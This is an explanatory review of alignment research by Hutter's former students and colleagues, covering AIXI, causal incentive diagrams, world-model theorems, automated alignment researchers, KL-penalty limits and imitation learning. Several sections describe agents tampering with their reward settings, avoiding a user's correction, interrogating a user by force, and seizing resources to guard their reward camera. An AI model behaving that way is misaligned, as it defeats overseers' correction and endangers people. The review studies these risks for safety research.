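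A computer can approximate the pessimistic value from below, with estimates that only rise, if it can do the same for the utility function and the probabilities. It can't always do this under the death reading when rewards can be negative. The improvement doesn't make AIXI any easier to approximate than Leike and Hutter had already shown. Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. A well-founded way of rescaling the probabilities might be better.

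The textbook's background chapter suggests several ways to extend semimeasures to finished histories as well as endless ones. In this paper, Wyeth and Hutter developed one of them into a full theory.

### Is AIXI a useful model for safety?

A 2026 essay, *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, defends the theory against researchers who use AIXI mainly as an example of what not to do. Its author, who admits a career interest in the answer, compares approaches to safety by how much of an agent's workings they assume designers can see and adjust. In AIXI, the predictions, the goal and the planning are separate. Language models trained only on text provide explicit predictions, but later training with rewards produces behaviour without a separate planner that anyone can inspect. The essay concedes that the theory may therefore overestimate what designers can control.

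Its author argues that the embeddedness objection matters less than it once seemed to. AI systems are currently speeding up their own development by helping to write software, which looks little like the self-rewriting agents critics had in mind.

A commenter objected that AIXI does not capture inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system pursues the goal it was trained on. AIXI pursues its reward by definition, whereas a neural network might learn to pursue something else that happened to earn reward during training. The author replied that AIXI still has to learn what produces its rewards. If its prior gives too much weight to a false explanation, it may act on that explanation indefinitely, which could look to an observer much like having the wrong goal. But the mistake would be in its beliefs, and the author was unsure whether studying it would explain how a neural network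 comes to have a different goal.

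## Alignment research by former members since 2019

The wireheading papers of 2011–2018 were about what an agent would do if it could tamper with its reward. Everitt, Leike and Cohen all continued to work on that problem or closely related ones. Everitt drew causal diagrams of agents' incentives, Leike trained language models from human judgements, and Cohen went on proving theorems about ideal agents, usually with Hutter.

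### Drawing an agent's incentives

A causal influence diagram shows an agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) applies these diagrams to a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The agent's designers want only diamonds there. The program that calculates the reward has one setting for rocks and one for diamonds, each either +1 or −1, and multiplies each setting by the number of those objects in the goal area. At first the settings are the wrong way round, so rocks earn points and diamonds lose them. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both settings. The agent can also flip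 a setting itself by standing on that setting's cell in the grid.

An ordinary reinforcement learner that plans perfectly changes both settings to +1 and collects everything. In the diagram, one path leads from its action to its reward through the settings, and another through the positions of the objects. The designers want it to use only the second path.

*Agent Incentives* (2021), which Everitt wrote with Legg and others, calls the general phenomenon an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive over a variable X if it can increase its utility by influencing X, apart from any other effects of its decision. An earlier paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), tests for the incentive by holding the agent's decision fixed and giving X the value it would have had after a different decision d. If expected utility changes for some d, the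 agent can benefit from controlling X.

For example, suppose a recommender system earns a point for every like. It picks a post that makes people angry, and the post gets 10 likes on average. The same post would get only 6 if people were in the mood a calmer post would have produced. The other 4 likes come from the change in mood, so the system has an incentive to control people's moods.

To have an incentive to control X, the agent must also be able to influence it. A farmer would gain from controlling the rain but has no incentive to do so, because nothing the farmer does affects it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) includes this restriction because incentives should help to predict behaviour. So if the diagram has no path from a decision through X to the utility, the agent has no incentive to control X, however capable it is. A path shows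 only that the incentive is possible, since X may make no difference.

Everitt and colleagues used this criterion to compare several designs for the agent in the grid.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reward under whatever settings apply at each step | Sets both to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Plans for changed settings | Reward under today's settings, knowing that new settings would change its behaviour | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
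| Ignores changed settings | Reward under today's settings, as if it would always act on them | Leaves the settings alone, doesn't avoid the user, and gathers diamonds |
| Direct learner | The intended reward, with the user's corrections as evidence | Visits the user at once, then gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual | Reward under the settings that a fixed, safe policy would have led to | Predicts the correction and gathers diamonds |

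The agent that plans for changed settings is the "realistic" agent from the 2016 paper on self-modification. The agent that ignores such changes lets the user correct it, but it also has no incentive to protect its settings from accidents. The direct learner has an incentive to get better information about the intended reward, and Everitt and colleagues note that this could lead it to interrogate the user by force. Its designers also have to specify how the user's corrections relate to what the user wants. If they get this wrong, the agent may ignore a valid correction.

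These results hold only if certain arrows are missing from the diagram. For instance, the settings must not affect the rest of the world. If other agents could read them, an agent might change its own settings to convince the others that it would cooperate. The diagram makes such assumptions visible, but someone still has to check them against the real system.

### When an agent must have learned how the world works

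Many trained agents have no separate world model that researchers can inspect. Everitt and Jonathan Richens, a colleague at DeepMind, asked whether a sufficiently capable agent must have learned a model of the world anyway.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent which copes with a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. For example, someone who has only watched barometers and storms knows that they go together, but may not know which affects the other. This matters only when somebody pushes the needle by hand, because a forecaster who knows that the needle doesn't cause storms will then ignore it.

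The proof recovers this structure from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent bets on whether it will rain. Under one change to the world, betting on rain scores 3 points more than betting against it, and under another, it scores 1 point less. If the agent knows that the first change happens with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, its best bet switches where 3p = 1 − p, at p = ¼. The switching point gives the ratio of the two advantages. Enough switching points identify the causal links and probabilities among all the variables that affect the agent's utility. If the agent falls slightly short of the best policy, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall.

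The theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect its surroundings, such as forecasting and diagnosis. It also fails for some finely tuned environments, where a variable affects the spread of outcomes but never their average.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, with Everitt among the authors, turned to agents that do change their surroundings. Their agent keeps to one environment and pursues many goals, each with up to n steps. Its chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They proved that anyone who can query the agent's policy can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

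√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70 per cent of the time. Someone tells the agent to pull it 100 times and achieve one of two goals: the door opens more than k times, or it opens k times or fewer. The agent must commit to one goal with its first action. A perfect agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 69, and "k or fewer" from 70 onwards. The point where it switches reveals the 70 per cent probability, even if nothing inside the agent looks like a model.

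For a transition with a probability of ½ and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 with goals of 11 steps, 0.07 with 101 steps and 0.02 with 1,001. Even an agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best one must have learned that probability to within about 0.07 if its goals run to 1,001 steps. An agent can still know little about rare events, because with 101 steps and a δ of 0.1, the error bound for a transition with a probability of 0.001 is almost five times the probability itself.

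Agents that optimize only for the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect policy for such an agent gives no information about the transition probabilities.

They tested the method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average. Its error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

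Richens and colleagues concluded that there is no "model-free" route to general agents, but the theorem shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. It also assumes a finite, fully observed environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. These assumptions exclude Hutter's two doors and most of the general setting studied in Canberra. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses the assumption of full observation.

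Overseers could improve safety by extracting a model from an agent that knows more than they do and using it to check the agent's plans. The extraction becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks. Richens and colleagues have so far demonstrated it on 20 states, and they leave methods for larger systems to future work.

### Leike at OpenAI and Anthropic

Leike proposed reward modelling as a research programme in 2018 and applied it to language models after joining OpenAI in 2021. He was a senior author on the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. In July 2023 OpenAI put him and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, in charge of a new "superalignment" team. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, and set a four-year target for working out how to control systems much more capable than people. The team planned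 to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and have it do much of the work.

In one experiment, the team used a weak model in place of human supervisors and trained a strong model on its answers, including the mistakes. If, for example, the weak model scores 60 per cent on a task and the strong model would score 80 per cent after training on correct answers, the performance gap is 20 points. A strong model that scores 72 per cent after training on the weak model's answers has recovered 12 of those points, or 60 per cent of the gap.

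Leike resigned in May 2024, in the same week as Sutskever. In posts on X, he wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities, until they reached a breaking point. He thought the company should spend far more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and alignment. He wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to new products. OpenAI dissolved the team. By the end of the month Leike was at Anthropic, where he planned to continue the same work.

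In April 2026 an Anthropic team that included Leike reported an early version of the automated researcher in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues). The team gave AI agents the problem of weak supervision that Leike's OpenAI team had studied. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and built on the results. Jengar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* that human researchers recovered 23 per cent of the performance gap in seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 per cent in five. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

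The problem suited the agents well because a single number measures whether an idea worked, and an agent can try again as often as its budget allows. Many questions in alignment have no such number. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents the work as a test of whether models can help alignment research keep up with their own progress.

In a second study, in August 2026, the agents had the broader task of retraining models to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic reported improvements on all ten without a loss of ability. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. A model that started at 60 per cent would therefore reach 94 per cent with the agents' methods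 and 68 per cent with the humans'. The agents' methods also worked on tests they hadn't used during development and on models more than four times as large, which makes it less likely that they had merely learned to satisfy particular tests. All these figures come from Anthropic itself.

Leike is listed as an author on the April study. His influence also shows in the August study, which he did not co-write but which cites the April study and a 2023 piece he wrote with Sutskever.

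### Why an agent might take over its reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) revived the wireheading argument in a form that doesn't start from AIXI. In its example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent could explain its rewards by the number on the box or by the number the camera sees. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, every observation fits both explanations.

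The argument has six premises:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its environment, so it will consider both explanations.
2. It understands the value of information and acts on it. It will therefore see the point of a test, such as holding a card that reads "1" in front of the camera while the box shows something else.
3. It has no strong built-in preference for the box explanation.
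4. The test costs little under either explanation. The agent therefore carries it out, and finds that its reward follows the camera.
5. If the agent has a wide enough range of actions, some course of action would secure its reward for good.
6. An advanced agent can usually beat a less capable opponent when winning is possible, so people would fail to stop it.

An agent can always make its reward a little more secure by using more resources to guard the camera. According to the University of Oxford's summary, this process ends in a competition for energy that leaves people with none for growing food.

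Several premises are open to doubt. Training might give an agent a strong preference for the box explanation, contrary to premise 3. The test in premise 4 could greatly reduce the agent's expected reward if it expects people to notice the card and switch the agent off. A chess program has too few actions for premise 5 to apply.

Other critics argue that trained agents won't try to maximise reward at all. People learn partly through dopamine, for example, but few devote their lives to seeking it. In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen responds by imagining an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out what produces reward in each game and then do it. Cohen argues that an agent that has learned this strategy would at least consider it elsewhere. He attributes people's lack of interest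 in maximising dopamine to innate instincts, which a pure reinforcement learner wouldn't have.

This reply is convincing for agents that must learn new reward rules quickly. It's weaker for an agent trained on one familiar kind of task, which could earn high reward if its goal were to do that task well. Cohen claims only that a successful agent would take the camera explanation seriously, but the argument then depends more on premise 3.

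The essay also puts numbers on the risk. Cohen gives deliberately generous chances to every way he can see for humanity to survive.

| Way to survive | Chance |
|---|---|
| Governments ban dangerous agents and enforce the ban | 20% |
| One group stops everyone else, using conventional means or less advanced AI | 15% |
| One group stops everyone else, using very advanced AI built to break a premise | 13% |
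| Almost nobody builds such agents carelessly | 3% |
| At least one premise fails for every dangerous agent | 10% |

The estimates add up to 61 per cent, which leaves at least 39 per cent for catastrophe. Adding them assumes that no two happen together, and any overlap would lower the total. The total also depends on Cohen's personal estimates and on the list being complete. In particular, the 10 per cent in the last row assumes that the argument is sound for nearly every kind of advanced agent people might build.

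### Why staying close to a human model can fail

Developers of language models already limit how far an agent can go in pursuit of reward. They first train a model to predict human text, then train it further with rewards and penalise it for moving away from the original model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / β(a) )

where π is the new policy, β is the original one and the sum runs over possible actions. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. An action that β never takes makes the divergence infinite if π takes it, so the penalty looks like a strong safeguard.

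It is much weaker if β only imitates the people the developers trust. If these people never take a certain harmful action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 per cent, the imitator is only 0.01 nats from the people by this measure. An agent that copies the imitator exactly is at a distance of 0 from the imitator but infinitely far from the people.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024, presented at the UAI conference in 2025), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues proved that the problem is severe for an ideal Bayesian imitator. For any program that imitates people, a slightly longer program behaves identically until some simple event that has never happened before, and from then on pursues the highest possible reward. Both fit all the past data equally well, so more data of the same kind can't separate them. If the addition takes 20 bits, the longer program keeps about a millionth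 of the shorter one's weight. An agent that waits for the event can then seek reward for the rest of its life while diverging from the imitator by a total of about 20 bits, or 14 nats.

More training data helps only by using up the simple events that haven't happened yet, and these run out extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to the way self-driving car companies keep encountering new road conditions despite having enormous amounts of data.

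They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent playing a teacher earned more reward when another model scored a student's replies as more positive. Mixtral played the student and was also the original policy. They limited the agent's total divergence from that policy to either 10 or 20 nats per conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments).

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either. The scoring model gave each silence a neutral reward of 0.5, and short turns left room for more rewards. Starting to be silent uses much more of the budget than staying silent. If a model would fall silent in one conversation in a thousand, doing so every time uses 6.9 nats. If the model, once silent, would stay silent with a probability of 0.99 at each step, another hundred silent steps use only about 1 nat more. The agents used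 most of their budgets this way in their first few replies.

A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the original model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original model above the 10-nat agents 85 per cent of the time and above the 20-nat agents 89 per cent.

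The experiment shows that an agent can turn a rare, simple habit of its original model into its normal behaviour without exceeding a tight limit, but this supports only part of the theory. In the proof, the dangerous behaviour is simple because "get the most reward" is a short instruction, whereas the silence in the experiment is simple for unrelated reasons. Mixtral also isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the results come from six agents, after the team discarded a seventh that had learned too little.

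As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which Cohen and Hutter had developed with Neel Nanda in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022). It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model puts "left" at 0.7 and "right" at 0.3, and another puts both at 0.5, the imitator gives "left" 0.5 and "right" 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the person for help. As long as the correct model is in the set, an action that the person would never take gets a probability of zero, so no amount of reward can make the agent take it. The designers can make it as likely as they wish that the set contains the correct model.

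The agent asks for help less often over time, but nobody knows how to build a practical version for large models. The method would also limit an agent whose best ideas would not occur to any person.

### Imitation without a reward

Imitation alone should be safer if pursuing reward is what brings out an imitator's rare bad habits. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue for its safety in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would use such control to let everyone die. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and training pushes the system to imitate people well.

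An obvious objection is that nobody has ever had such power, so people's behaviour is weak evidence of what they, or a faithful copy of them, would do with it. The argument is stronger on the first point, since an imitator that only does what people do wouldn't seize control to begin with.

Cohen and Hutter spend most of the paper answering six arguments for expecting disaster anyway. One, from Yudkowsky, is that a system that predicts people well must decide what to think about, and the part that decides this, whose goal is accurate prediction, might seize the world's computers to serve that goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected a calculation inside the machine. A model in which those choices affect nothing else is simpler than one in which they also affect the outside world, so the part has no reason to expect that they do.

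Christiano makes another argument, about intelligent beings in some other universe. A good predictor might give weight to the possibility that such beings are generating its data and will insert a harmful "mistake" at the right moment to gain influence over our world. To match the data, the beings would have to choose our world from a great many that they might want to influence. Cohen and Hutter answer that it's simpler to suppose the data come directly from such a world, without the beings. Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct.

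Both replies depend on which of two hypotheses is simpler, and nobody can calculate that for a real network. Leike and Hutter had shown in 2015 how much can depend on the choice of machine used to measure simplicity. The replies make the two stories look implausible but don't rule them out, which is consistent with the "probably" in the title. They also apply only to models trained purely to imitate, whereas the leading language models have also been trained with rewards.

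### Legg's work and present posts

Legg has recently contributed to safety research mostly as a senior co-author and adviser. Besides the 2021 paper on incentives, he and Everitt co-wrote Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) with many others. The paper concentrates on deliberate misuse and misaligned systems. It proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train models using the judgments of people who have AI help in assessing the models' work, and the second is to monitor and restrict models in case that training fails. The company said at the time that Legg, its Chief AGI Scientist, led an internal council on the safety of artificial general intelligence.

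On 16 September 2026 the company launched the DeepMind Institute, which Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, describes as a forum for researchers inside and outside the company. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, says its subjects range from safety to how people might share in the growth that AI brings. The launch does not in itself change Legg's post.

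The table shows where each of the main former members worked according to the latest dated record, so some may have moved since. The current jobs of Lattimore, Sunehag, Aslanides and Veness are unconfirmed.

| Researcher | Post | Date | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | April 2026 | Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog |
| Marcus Hutter | Google DeepMind | November 2025 | Google DeepMind's list of publications |
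| Tom Everitt | Google DeepMind | June 2025 | Paper on world models |
| Laurent Orseau | Google DeepMind | 2025 | Paper on prompts and in-context learning |
| Shane Legg | Google DeepMind | April 2025 | Google DeepMind's account of its safety work |
| Michael Cohen | University of California, Berkeley | October 2024 | Paper on imitative base policies |
| Elliot Catt | Google DeepMind | May 2024 | The textbook with Hutter and Quarel |
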